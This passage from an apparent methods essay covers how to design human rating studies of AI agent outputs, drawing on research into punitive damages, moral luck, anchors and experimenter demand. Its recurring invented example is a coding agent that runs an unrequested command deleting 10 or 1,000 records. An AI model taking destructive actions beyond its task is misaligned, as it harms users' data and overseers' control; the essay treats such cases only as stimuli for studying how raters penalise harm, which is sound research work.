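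Many participants apparently compared the number they were rating with the numbers on the scale itself. In the first experiment, 54.5% of those who rated 9 on the numbered scale answered "9". Participants rating 221 couldn't answer "221" on a scale that stopped at 10, but 53.1% did so on the longer scale. Birnbaum's instructions may have encouraged this, since "1 = very very small" could mean that the number 1 is very small.

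Leong and colleagues then used only the slider to look for effects that the scale could not explain. Participants rated −2 as larger than 2, by 2.37 to 1.58, presumably because −2 makes people think of negative numbers, among which it is not especially small. They also rated 9 as larger than 009, by 2.43 to 1.94, presumably because the leading zeros suggest numbers of up to three digits. This second difference was small, but 9 and 009 are the same number, so it must come from how the number was written.

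So the famous result came from the response scale, but Birnbaum's general warning still holds. People who see different items can use different reference sets, and their average ratings may then rank the items differently from how every one of them would. Different reference sets can also hide a real difference. Leong and colleagues cite research on gambles in which people judged possible losses only against other losses, which obscured how much more losses mattered to them than gains. They also caution that researchers can't tell in advance which items will cause trouble, since 9 and 221 looked like an obvious case but wasn't.

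Small details of a transcript could have similar effects. The leading zeros in the log entry "0000010 records deleted" suggest a database with millions of records, so the experimenter should print counts without them. The experimenter can also ask raters afterwards which other incidents they had in mind.

### Agreement about wrongs, disagreement about sums

The choice of question and scale also affects how strongly ratings respond to harm and how much raters agree. The 1998 study of punitive damages by Kahneman and colleagues measured both. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the design. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how much the company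 should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

For four of the ten cases, the researchers wrote a more harmful and a less harmful version in which the company behaved the same way. Each participant saw only one version. The study therefore closely resembles the separate-evaluation half of the test, although the wrongdoers were companies and the injuries were described rather than counted.

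To measure agreement, the researchers simulated juries by drawing random groups of 12 responses to each case and taking each group's median as its verdict. They then calculated the correlation between the verdicts of one set of juries and those of another across all the cases, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Question | Correlation between juries | Effect of greater harm |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous was the behaviour? (0–6) | 0.87 | No effect found |
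| How much should the company be punished? (0–6) | 0.89 | Small but statistically significant increase |
| How much should it pay? (dollars) | 0.42 | Average award rose from $727,599 to $1,171,251 |

The more harmful version raised the average award by about 61%. It raised the punishment rating in all eight matched pairs for which Sunstein and colleagues list results, but only by about 0.3 points on average. Participants were told to assume that every victim had already received $200,000 in compensation, which may have made the injuries seem more alike than they were. Even so, dollar awards responded most to harm and varied most between juries.

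The researchers attribute the disagreement over dollars to the lack of a modulus, a reference case with a fixed number attached, like the bicycle theft in the crime survey. Without one, two people may agree that one case is two and a half times as bad as another, but one person may give the cases 500 and 200 while the other gives them 25 and 10.

Differences between raters' units are a serious problem for an open-ended scale in separate evaluation. When each person rates several cases, the experimenter can calculate the ratios between that person's ratings and ignore the units. A rater who sees one transcript gives only one number, so there is no ratio to calculate, and the differences in units can easily hide the difference between 10 and 1,000 records. To use an open-ended scale in separate evaluation, an experimenter needs a reference case, a very large sample, or both.

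Judging one item alone can also make ratings on bounded scales flatter. Participants received their first case in a separate envelope and judged it before they saw the other nine. They tended to place that first case near the middle of the scale. With other cases for comparison, serious cases seemed more serious and mild ones milder. The researchers considered this effect modest and much less important than the noise in dollar awards.

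Sunstein and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of scale. Jurors would rate the deserved punishment on a bounded scale, and a formula estimated from a large sample would convert the rating into dollars. In the median case, awards that simulated juries set directly in dollars had more than twice the error of converted awards. A developer could convert ratings of AI outputs into training penalties in the same way. The conversion would reduce noise, but if raters gave both delete transcripts the same rating, both would get the same penalty.

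### Choosing the question and the scale

If people judge AI agents as these participants judged companies, the wording of the question will strongly affect their ratings. "How badly did the agent behave?" is close to the question about outrage, and harm did not affect people's answers to that one. "How far should this output be marked down?" is closer to the question about punishment, where harm did affect the answers. If raters are asked for "overall quality", each has to decide which of these questions to answer. A study of training should use the wording that the developer's own raters see, because the aim is to learn what those ratings reflect.

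A longer scale gives raters more room below the baseline, but they still have to decide how many points 1,000 records are worth. It also doesn't remove the influence of the reference set. *How are personality judgments made?* reports five experiments in which people rated the same person differently depending on the others in the comparison group. The results were the same whether participants used a 7-point scale, a 990-point task or a choice between two answers.

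The numbers on a long scale can also prompt answers. The second experiment by Leong and colleagues varied only the top of the scale. If their size ratings were penalties, the proportionality exponent would be about −0.1 on the 1–10 scale and about 0.6 on the 1–1,000 scale, though both groups presumably understood numbers equally well. Raters who judge an agent's work are less likely to copy a number than people who judge the size of a number, and Leong and colleagues doubt that the confusion arises in most experiments. But a 0–100 scale contains 10 and not 1,000, so there is some risk. A slider with labelled ends and no visible numbers avoids this risk and still records fine differences.

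### Giving raters something to compare with

Labelled anchor cases are examples attached to particular points on the scale. For the coding agent, a 5 out of 7 might be labelled "reformats a file it was not asked to touch", and a 2 "sends a confidential draft to the wrong customer". These labels give raters a shared idea of what a 2 means, so they rely less on whichever incidents come to mind. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments on compensation for pain and suffering in which awards varied much less when participants were first shown the average award for the injury, the usual range, or the awards in four similar cases.

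Anchors can also pull ratings towards an arbitrary value. Sunstein and colleagues note that a suggested number sways people more easily when they are unsure of their own. This applies to a rater who has no idea what 1,000 records are worth. Anchors, like the reference case for an open-ended scale, should describe other kinds of harm, so that raters don't compare the transcript with another data loss. But such anchors are less help in judging whether 1,000 records is a lot, and people's judgments can also reverse when they compare different kinds of harm.

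Telling raters the range of possible harms addresses low evaluability. In another invented example, the instructions might say that past accidents of this kind destroyed between 1 and 50,000 records. As the exam and CD player experiments showed, this can make isolated ratings much more sensitive to size. The choice of range also affects the result, because a given difference counts for more in a narrow range than in a wide one. A range of 10 to 1,000 would be the worst choice, because each rater would learn that the transcript showed either the smallest or the largest possible loss, and would know about the other version without having seen it.

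Giving raters a range can even be enough to make their penalties exactly proportional to harm. Suppose the instructions give a range of 0 to 1,000 records, and a rater takes 5 points off for the maximum and proportionally less for smaller losses. The penalty for 10 records is then 0.05 points, and the exponent is exactly 1. The rater may have no opinion about whether penalties should be proportional to harm, and may just have copied each loss's position in the range onto the rating scale.

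The range should therefore come from real incidents, extend well beyond both versions and be identical for every rater. When the ranges differed in a study from Hsee's 1998 paper, students rated a friend who gave them a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, as more generous than a friend who gave them a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The average ratings were 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat on a scale from 0 to 6.

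Giving a range to only half of the raters lets the experimenter test whether knowing it changes their ratings. If the informed raters penalise the larger loss much more heavily and the uninformed raters do not, the flat ratings probably came from a lack of knowledge. The informed raters still rate one transcript each, but they have part of the information that joint evaluation would give them, so the experimenter should report the two groups separately.

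Practice items let raters get used to the scale and reveal whether they have misunderstood the instructions. They also become part of the set against which raters judge later items. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* describes the usual experimental finding that people who see many small values and few large ones rate the small values further apart than the large ones, and that the opposite happens when most of the values are large. This happens because a rating depends partly on an item's rank among the others.

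An experimenter could therefore change the result by accident through the choice of practice transcripts. Losses of 20, 50, 200 and 600 records would put four cases between the two test versions and push their ratings apart, while losses of 2,000 records or more would put none between them. Practising on faults with no countable loss, such as a wrong answer or a rude message, is safer. Every rater should get the same practice items, since a very serious fault can make whatever follows look mild.

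### One output per rater or many

Showing each rater a single output keeps evaluation purely separate but requires many raters. In the first invented example, the two versions averaged 2.1 and 1.9. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experimenter needs about 880 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 35 per version would be enough to detect a difference of a full point. With one rating from each person, the experimenter also cannot tell a harsh rater from one who thought the output was unusually bad.

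If each rater judges many outputs, the experimenter needs fewer people and can correct for harshness by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings. But raters then compare later outputs with earlier ones. In a long series, each rating also tends to drift towards the previous one.

The punitive damages study suggests a compromise. Each rater judges ten outputs with ten different faults, and only one of the outputs is a version of the delete transcript. The experimenter randomises the order, so some raters judge the delete transcript before any other output, which makes their ratings of it purely separate. The experimenter can then compare these ratings with those of raters who saw it later. If the gap between the two versions is about the same in both groups, the other outputs have probably not distorted the gap, and the experimenter can combine the data.

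Adding the harmless baseline to the ten outputs would let the experimenter calculate a penalty for each rater instead of only for each group. A rater who sees the baseline learns what the agent does when it deletes nothing, but not whether 10 or 1,000 records is a large loss, so the size of the harm remains a separate judgment. But the comparison makes the unrequested command more noticeable and may increase the penalty for it in both versions. Since a larger penalty for the act lowers the exponent, the experimenter should either show the baseline to every rater or keep it in a separate group throughout the study.

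## Showing the outputs side by side

A rater who sees both delete transcripts can compare the number of records directly, which makes the number easier to judge. Sometimes this makes penalties respond more strongly to harm. But it can also weaken the response, because a rater who sees that two agents did exactly the same thing may decide that a difference in outcome shouldn't count.

### Forms of joint evaluation

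The form closest to separate evaluation has the rater score both transcripts on one screen, using the same question and scale as separate raters. This gives the experimenter a penalty for each version, so the two modes can be compared directly. Both scores come from the same person, so a harsh rater lowers both and leaves the gap roughly unchanged. A coarse scale can still hide a small difference, because someone who thinks the larger loss is slightly worse may give both transcripts a 2.

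In a forced choice, the rater picks the worse of the two outputs. This is quick, and a rater who would give both outputs the lowest score can still pick one. But the choice shows only which output is worse, not by how much.

A forced choice without ties also cannot show that raters think size is irrelevant, because they have no way to say so. Suppose all 100 raters in an invented study consider the two deletions equally bad. If they pick at random, about 50 will choose the 1,000-record version, and the raters will seem evenly split over which loss is worse. If they all break the tie using the only visible difference, all 100 may choose the 1,000-record version, and they will seem to agree that size matters. Mixed opinions are just as hard to interpret. If 40 raters think the larger loss is worse and the other 60 see no difference and pick at random, about 70 will choose the larger loss. The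 result would be the same if 70 thought the larger loss was worse and 30 thought the smaller one was.

Allowing the answer "equally bad" lets the experimenter tell these cases apart. Some raters may use it because they can't decide, so a separate "can't tell" option is useful. The experimenter can also ask raters who pick one output how much worse it is.

A more direct approach is to ask raters whether both outputs deserve the same penalty. Kneer and Machery asked this kind of question about two fictional mothers, Anna and Beth, who each leave a two-year-old standing beside a filled bath for five minutes. Anna's son drowns and Beth's comes to no harm. Participants read both stories and rated how far they agreed that Anna deserved just as much punishment as Beth. Raters give their views on the principle itself, but they can also tell from the question what the study is about, which invites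 demand effects. Disagreement also doesn't show which output a rater thinks deserves the heavier penalty.

In an intermediate form, each rater sees the versions in turn. For example, a rater scores the 10-record transcript without knowing that another is coming, then sees and scores the 1,000-record transcript. If half of the raters start with each version, their first scores make up a complete separate evaluation, so the experimenter gets both kinds of data from the same people. However, the first score limits the second. A rater who has given the small loss a 2 has only one point left for marking down the large one. Letting raters revise both scores at the end avoids this, provided the experimenter also keeps the original scores.

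Kneer and Machery also ran a version in which 140 people read a single story and imagined two endings. This made it obvious that the person's conduct and knowledge were the same in both. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be one transcript followed by two possible deletion counts. This format suits only the lucky-harm design, because an agent that reads the count before deleting has different information in the two versions.

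### Assigning raters and arranging the screen

To compare separate and joint evaluation fairly, the experimenter should recruit everyone from one pool over the same period and randomly assign each person to see the 10-record transcript, the 1,000-record transcript or both. Kneer and Machery recruited their separate and joint raters as two samples, with average ages of about 30 and 37, so part of any difference between the two sets of ratings could come from differences between the people.

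Joint raters have twice as much to read, so more of them may lose track or give up. Kneer and Machery excluded people who failed an attention or comprehension check, about a fifth of the sample in each mode, and found that including them made no important difference. For the delete transcripts, a simple check is to ask raters afterwards how many records each agent destroyed. Highlighting the two counts would make them hard to miss but would also suggest the study's purpose.

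Raters may treat the transcript they read first as the standard for the second, and some may favour the left-hand option regardless of content. The experimenter should randomise which transcript appears on the left and, independently, which one the rater scores first. Randomising stops a position preference from favouring one version, but the preference can still reduce the majority in a forced choice. If 80 of 100 raters choose the larger loss because they think it is worse, and 20 always pick the left-hand transcript, about 90 will choose the larger loss. In Kneer and Machery's joint experiment, everyone read about the drowned child first and rated his mother first, so we can't tell from the results whether the order mattered.

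### Calculating the effect of mode

Each mode produces a gap, which is the rating of the 10-record version minus the rating of the 1,000-record version. The effect of mode is the difference between the two gaps:

effect of mode = (joint rating at 10 − joint rating at 1,000) − (separate rating at 10 − separate rating at 1,000)

In the invented example, the ratings differ by 4 − 1 = 3 points in joint evaluation and by 3 − 2 = 1 point in separate evaluation, so joint evaluation widens the gap by 2 points.

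The baseline cancels out within each mode, so it isn't in the formula. A general change in harshness also cancels out. If the joint raters had given the two versions 2 and 1, each rating would be a point lower than in separate evaluation, but the gap would still be 1 and the effect of mode would be 0.

The experimenter should also report which ratings moved. In the example, half of the effect comes from rating the small loss more leniently and half from rating the large one more severely. The true effect may also be larger than 2 points, because the scale has a ceiling.

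To tell whether the mode made a difference, the experimenter needs to test the difference between the joint and separate gaps. A common mistake is to test each gap on its own and conclude that the mode mattered because only the joint gap is statistically significant. Suppose that 100 people rate each version separately and another 100 rate both. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the two scores from each joint rater have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then about 0.21 points for the separate gap, 0.15 for the joint gap and 0.26 for the difference between them. If the gaps differed by 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 1.5 to 2.5 points.

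The answer can depend on whether the experimenter compares penalties in points or in proportions. If separate raters took off 2 points for the small loss and 4 for the large one, and joint raters took off 1 and 2, the gap would shrink from 2 points to 1, but the exponent would be about 0.15 in both modes. In the main example, the gap and the exponent both rise, so the two measures agree. The experimenter should choose the measure before collecting any ratings.

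### Comparing different kinds of harm

Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, had 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas, judge legal cases in turn to test whether judgments that seem sensible alone still seem sensible together. Each participant received two short cases, one about a physical injury and one about a financial loss. In one pair, a child was hospitalized after a childproof safety cap failed, and another company sold repainted cars as new. Every defendant was a large company with annual profits of around $150 million, and participants were to assume that the plaintiff had already won $500,000 in compensation.

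Participants first judged one case alone. They then saw the other, said whether that company deserved more punishment than the first, the same or less, and judged it on the same scale. A third of them rated the appropriate punishment from 0 to 8, and the rest set punitive damages in dollars. Averaged over the three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged the injury alone and $2.25 million when they had just compared it with a financial case. The median rose for all three injury cases but did not change significantly for any financial case. The 0–8 ratings followed a similar pattern, so the shift was not limited to dollar awards. When the researchers asked about public causes, people likewise gave more weight to threats to human health when they compared them with threats to the environment.

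According to Sunstein and colleagues, people who judge a case alone compare it with others of its kind, such as an injury with other injuries or a fraud with other frauds. Most people think physical injury is generally worse than financial loss, but this belief has little influence on their judgments until they see a case of each kind.

Both deletion transcripts involve lost data, so they belong to the same category, and Sunstein and colleagues expect people to rank cases within a category the same way whether they see them alone or together. Their experiment is therefore not evidence that comparison would widen the gap between the penalties for deleting 10 and 1,000 records. It is more relevant to a developer who wants consistent penalties for different kinds of fault, such as deleting records and giving dangerous medical advice. Raters who see each fault alone might give both a 2, even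 if they would consider the medical advice far worse when they see the two side by side.

Sunstein and colleagues cite research in which two things seemed further apart when the more prominent one was the subject of the comparison. "How bad is the 1,000-record deletion compared with the 10-record one?" may therefore produce a larger difference than the reverse question, so it is safer to ask half the raters each version.

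Some related evidence comes from real courts. Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells reasoned that judges, who see many kinds of case, should resemble people who compare cases, while juries should resemble people who see only one. In their data, judges' punitive awards were much higher relative to compensation in bodily injury cases than in other cases, while the ratio for juries was about the same in both. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) welcome this support in their reply, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, but say they know of no direct evidence that judges spontaneously make such comparisons.

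The legal scholar Mark Kelman raised the more basic objection that consistency between cases is only one value among several, and that people sometimes judge better when they don't take a wider view. Sunstein and colleagues agree with both points. They write that coherence is "not a trumping value", and that a system with inconsistent penalties may be better than one that is consistent but pervasively unjust. They claim only that most people, in most conditions, would have more confidence in judgments they made in a broad context, and that the worst anomalies are worth correcting.

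In the original article, Sunstein and colleagues raise a harder problem for joint evaluation. They doubt that people have a consistent set of moral intuitions for a comparison to reveal. If people form their preferences on the spot, a joint judgment depends on its context just as a separate one does, and whoever chooses the comparison can influence the result. A well-chosen comparison could push an award up or down, which is partly why the researchers advised against simply showing juries other cases. An experimenter could likewise make a loss of 10 records look minor by showing it beside a loss of 1,000, or serious by showing it beside a loss of one.

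### When comparison shrinks the response to harm

In Kneer and Machery's experiments, outcomes mattered less to people who saw both cases. For separate evaluation, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. They rated on seven-point scales how wrong it was to leave the child, how blameworthy the mother was, how permissible her action was and how much punishment she deserved. For joint evaluation, 95 other people read both stories and answered each question for both mothers. Another 89 people answered the direct questions about whether the mothers should be judged alike.

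| Judgment | Effect of outcome, separate | Effect of outcome, joint | Gave both mothers the same rating | Agreed that both should be judged alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 87% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 82% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 52% |

The effects are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings in standard deviations. All four were smaller in joint evaluation. Although 87% of joint raters blamed Anna and Beth equally, the other 13% caused the average blame ratings to differ significantly. Reporting only the averages would hide how few people accounted for the difference.

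The form of joint evaluation also seems to matter. While 64% of joint raters gave the mothers equal punishment, only 52% of people asked directly agreed that the mothers deserved equal punishment, and fewer than a third agreed completely. The samples are small and made up of different people, so chance may explain part of the difference. Some raters may also have thought Anna deserved slightly more punishment but given both mothers the same whole number.

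The effect on punishment fell from 0.79 in separate ratings (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.08) to 0.47 in joint ones (0.30 to 0.64), but the fall is uncertain. Kneer and Machery report no test of the difference, and the intervals overlap. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the fall at 0.32, with a margin of error of about 0.34, so it could be zero.

In later experiments, the evidence that joint evaluation reduces the outcome effect is stronger for punishment than for blame. In one, a toymaker uses paint without testing it for lead, and in the unlucky version three children die. The effect on punishment was 1.07 among the 254 people who judged one version and about 0.6 among the 320 who judged both, but the effect on blame was around 0.3 in both groups. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, used a story about a farmer who spends her flood-protection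 budget on new kitchens for her workers. The effect on punishment fell from 1.18 in separate evaluation to 0.63 in joint evaluation, and the effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.49.

In each pair of stories, both people did the same thing with the same beliefs, but by luck one caused serious harm and the other caused none. The results therefore apply mainly to the lucky-harm version of the delete transcripts, although they compare harm with no harm, not a large loss with a small one. They don't predict what raters will do when one agent reads a count of 10, another reads a count of 1,000, and both go ahead.

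People who see only one story apparently use its ending to judge how dangerous the conduct was. In another of Kneer and Machery's experiments, with 566 people, those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was safe. This helps explain why separate raters judge the same conduct more negligent when it ends badly. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother had known or believed.

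People who see both stories can tell that the risk was the same. In the flood study, about four-fifths of joint raters gave the two farmers the same probability of a flood, to within 5 percentage points. Kneer and Skoczeń allowed this margin because participants used a slider, which makes it hard to enter the same number twice. Any joint study that uses sliders needs a similar rule, chosen in advance, for deciding when two penalties are equal.

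### Which differences raters endorse

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that joint evaluation can help to distinguish a bias from a considered view. If people respond to a feature when they see one case, but not when they see two cases that differ only in that feature, their original response was probably a mistake by their own standards. If they still respond to it when they see both cases, they presumably think the feature matters. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people think outcomes matter to punishment, since only 49% of joint raters gave the two farmers equal punishment. For blame, they find only tentative evidence that people think outcomes shouldn't matter. They also accept that a bias could persist even when people compare the cases.

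*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) offers a different explanation of why separate raters blame unlucky people more. Careless people cause more accidents, so someone who knows only that an accident happened can reasonably suspect carelessness. If so, separate raters need not be making a mistake, because they have less information than joint raters, who can see that the conduct was the same in both cases. Nobes and colleagues nevertheless found a strong direct effect of outcome on punishment in an experiment with 241 people. Participants usually assigned severe punishment only when they considered the person negligent and the outcome was bad.

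For the delete transcripts, this dispute is about how much raters have to guess. If the log shows everything the agent checked before running the command, a large loss gives raters little reason to suspect unseen carelessness. A gap that appeared only in separate evaluation would then be harder to defend as a sensible inference, though it might be reasonable if the log left out the agent's checks.

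Researchers also disagree about which judgments depend on outcomes. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, group blame with punishment and say that both depend on outcomes far more than judgments of wrongness do. Kneer and Machery found that judgments of blame were more like judgments of wrongness. This may be partly because they asked how "blameworthy" someone was, while the psychologist Fiery Cushman, whose earlier experiments linked blame with punishment, asked about "blame". Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that answers about "blame" depend more on the outcome. If such a small change in wording can alter the results, an experimenter who words the question differently in separate and joint evaluation could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of evaluation mode.

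People's reactions also differ from the principles they accept. Kneer and Machery point out that people can rarely compare a real event with a version that ended differently. Someone may sincerely believe that Anna and Beth are equally blameworthy and still react much more harshly when they hear only about Anna. Separate evaluation is better evidence of that reaction, and joint evaluation is better evidence of the principle.

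Joint evaluation therefore need not make raters more sensitive to harm. It shows which differences raters think should matter once they can see them, at least in the comparison the experimenter chose. Joint raters in a lucky-harm design may understand that one agent destroyed 100 times as many records and still give both delete transcripts the same score, because they decided that the difference should not affect the penalty. Equal scores alone would not show whether this was their reason.

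## Checking whether raters are answering the study's hint

Joint raters might also try to help by giving the scores they think the researchers want. When two delete transcripts are identical except for the counts of 10 and 1,000, anyone who reads both can work out that the study is about the number of records. One rater may decide that a careful person would mark the larger loss down more, and widen the gap between the scores. Another may suspect a check on whether people treat identical acts alike, and give both the same score. Psychologists call a change in answers caused by such guesses a demand effect.

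Separate raters also guess what the researchers want, but their guesses distort the results less. Someone who sees one transcript may suspect that the researchers want a harsh score for the unrequested command. That suspicion should lower the ratings of both versions by about the same amount, leaving the gap between them largely unchanged. Joint raters guess about the gap itself, so their guesses could create a false effect of evaluation mode or hide a real one.

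### From Orne to large online experiments

The idea goes back to Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), which opens with a passage from 1908 about subjects' "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), Orne described the subject as an active participant whose perception of the whole situation may profoundly affect what they do. According to Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*, people in one of his studies kept up a pointless paper-tearing task for hours simply because it was part of an experiment.

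Orne also used simulators, people who faced the same cues as the real participants but never underwent the treatment. If the simulators behaved like the real participants, the cues alone could explain the result. For the delete transcripts, an experimenter could describe the side-by-side task to a separate group and ask what scores a helpful rater would give. A close match with the real scores could mean that the raters were answering the study's hint, but it wouldn't prove it, since both groups may hold the same opinion about data loss.

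People who will tear paper for hours are clearly compliant, but that doesn't show how much compliance distorts an ordinary study. To measure this, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, told participants what the researchers wanted. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or investing in a risky project. Their weak hint began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and then predicted more or less of the behaviour than normal. Their strong hint began "You will do us a favor if you". They then compared people who received a hint to do more with people who received a hint to do less.

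The weak hints moved behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. The largest shift was 0.29, among people deciding how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it. The strong hints moved behaviour by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06. If individual ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these averages correspond to about 0.2 and 0.9 points. When the same people did a task first without a hint and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

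Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science studies with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one study, respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether the United States should attack it. Some read that the country was a democracy, and the hypothesis was that this would reduce support for an attack. Across the five studies, telling respondents the hypothesis did not make them more likely to confirm it.

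Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. In a study of attitudes to welfare, it added about 5 points, a borderline significant increase. Respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics showed no such increase. This suggests that some people can produce the result a researcher wants, but seem to need a stronger incentive than wanting to please the researcher.

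These studies may understate the risk for careful raters. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could not pick the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays the objection that this inattention explains the lack of demand effects. Raters who have to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it should be more attentive. In a sample representative of the US population, de Quidt and colleagues found that attentive people responded significantly more to hints. Screening out careless raters is good practice, but it may leave a group that responds more to hints.

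Most of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments also showed each respondent only one version, so a respondent who wanted to help had to imagine the other, whereas joint raters see both. De Quidt and colleagues quote a methodological review's prediction that demand effects will be stronger when the same person sees several versions. The Mummolo and Peterson experiment most similar to joint evaluation is mildly reassuring. Respondents saw two news items side by side, with different headlines and sources, and chose which they would rather read. Telling them that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party did not increase that preference.

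More recent evidence also suggests that demand effects are usually small. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that result for 2,254 people who received explicit cues. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to address them. But Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, found an exception when they gave strong, opposite hints to the two sides of a comparison. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in larger online samples they sometimes produced a difference where none existed. A large study could therefore find a small gap even if raters consider the two deletions equally bad.

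### Information and justification

Comparison can change ratings even when raters aren't trying to please the researchers. It gives them information that makes the number easier to judge, and it can prompt them to ask whether the difference justifies different scores.

Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, studied this second process with options that, like the delete transcripts, differ in only one attribute. They argue that the effect of comparison depends on the attribute's evaluability (how easy it is to judge alone) and justifiability (whether people believe they should base their decision on it). The number of programs a programmer has written, such as 100 or 200, is hard to judge alone but is seen as a good reason to prefer one candidate, so it has more effect in joint evaluation. People can easily judge whether a candidate belongs to a minority that faces discrimination,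 but they believe this shouldn't influence their decision, so it has more effect when they see one candidate at a time. Four experiments supported both predictions.

Whether the number of deleted records is a good reason for a heavier penalty depends on the study's design. When the harm is foreseeable, most raters would probably accept the count as a reason, and Li and Hsee's account predicts a wider gap between penalties in joint evaluation. When the harm depends on luck, comparison makes the count easier to judge, which would widen the gap, but harder to justify as a reason, which would narrow it. The two predictions that Li and Hsee tested don't establish which effect would be larger.

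A rater may give equal scores because she believes luck shouldn't count, or because she thinks the researchers are testing her fairness and adjusts her answer to suit them. The scores are the same either way, so the experimenter needs other evidence. A one-sentence hint about what the researchers expect should sway the second kind of rater more than the first. Asking some raters to write down a reason before they score should strengthen the influence of justifiability. If writing reasons changes the gap and the hint does not, justifiability is the better explanation.

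Some raters may also want to look fair to whoever reads their answers. Mummolo and Peterson treat this as a separate problem, called social desirability bias, because the answer that looks admirable may not be the one the researchers expect.

De Quidt and colleagues point out that when an experimenter stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, demand (the wish to please) is part of what the researcher wants to measure. People who rate outputs for a developer have a client and written guidelines, and they may score outputs as they think the client would like. That pressure affects the training data, so a study of training data should preserve it and remove only the pressure that comes from the study itself.

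### Making the purpose harder to guess

The simplest control is to mix the delete pair with filler pairs that differ in other ways. A rater might judge ten pairs, with the delete pair sixth. In most of the others, one agent is ruder, slower or less thorough than the other. Fillers make it harder to tell that the study is about harm size. But the delete pair still contains only one difference, so a rater can notice it and wonder why the researchers included it.

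Fillers can also show how raters respond to pairs in general. If 30% of raters give different scores to two transcripts that differ only in the name of a database table, a similar share may have scored the delete transcripts differently because they assume one output in every pair must be worse. Another filler should contain a difference that clearly matters, such as one repair that works and one that doesn't. Raters who score those two equally are probably inattentive or reluctant to score any pair differently, so their equal scores for the deletions mean little.

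The experimenter can also make the transcripts in each pair differ in several ways, such as the number of deleted records, whether the agent apologised, how long it took and whether it explained its repair. If the experimenter sets each feature independently at random, the effect of the number of deletions can be estimated because the other features average out over many pairs. Mummolo and Peterson cite political scientists who recommend such designs, called conjoint experiments, partly because participants find it harder to tell which feature interests the researcher.

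This disguise is better than fillers, but raters no longer see two outputs that differ only in the loss. If the count has less effect than in a simple pair, the demand effect may have weakened, or raters may have paid less attention to the count because they had other differences to consider. The extra features can also give raters an excuse. Someone who would feel uneasy about penalising bad luck can mark down the 1,000-record version and tell themselves that the missing apology was the reason.

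Joint evaluation gives raters both a second transcript and information about how much losses vary. To separate the effects of the two, the experimenter can tell separate raters the range of past losses, as described earlier. Suppose the gap between the two versions is 1 point in ordinary separate evaluation, 2.5 points when separate raters know the range, and 3 points in joint evaluation. Most of the increase then occurs without a second transcript, so a wish to treat two visible agents consistently can't explain it. It could still be a demand effect, because raters who are told how many records past accidents destroyed may infer that the number is supposed to matter. Giving ranges for several quantities, such as running time and number of files changed, would weaken that hint.

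### Bounding the effect with opposite hints

None of these controls measures how much demand remains. To measure it, the experimenter can adapt de Quidt and colleagues' method by giving some raters an explicit hint in one direction and others a hint in the opposite direction. If the explicit hints are at least as strong as any unspoken ones, the answer raters would give without demand lies between the two groups' results.

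Separate raters might be told that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to give a higher rating than they normally would, or a lower one. Joint raters might be told that the researchers expect people who read these instructions to rate the two outputs further apart than they normally would, or closer together. De Quidt and colleagues chose this kind of wording partly to avoid deceiving anyone, since the researchers do expect each hint to have the effect it describes.

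In the earlier invented ratings, the small and large losses score 3 and 2 in separate evaluation and 4 and 1 in joint evaluation, so the effect of mode is 2 points. Now suppose that weak hints move the separate ratings to 2.9 or 3.1 for the small loss and to 1.9 or 2.1 for the large one. To find the limits of the separate gap, the experimenter combines opposite hints:

smallest separate gap = 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8

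largest separate gap = 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2

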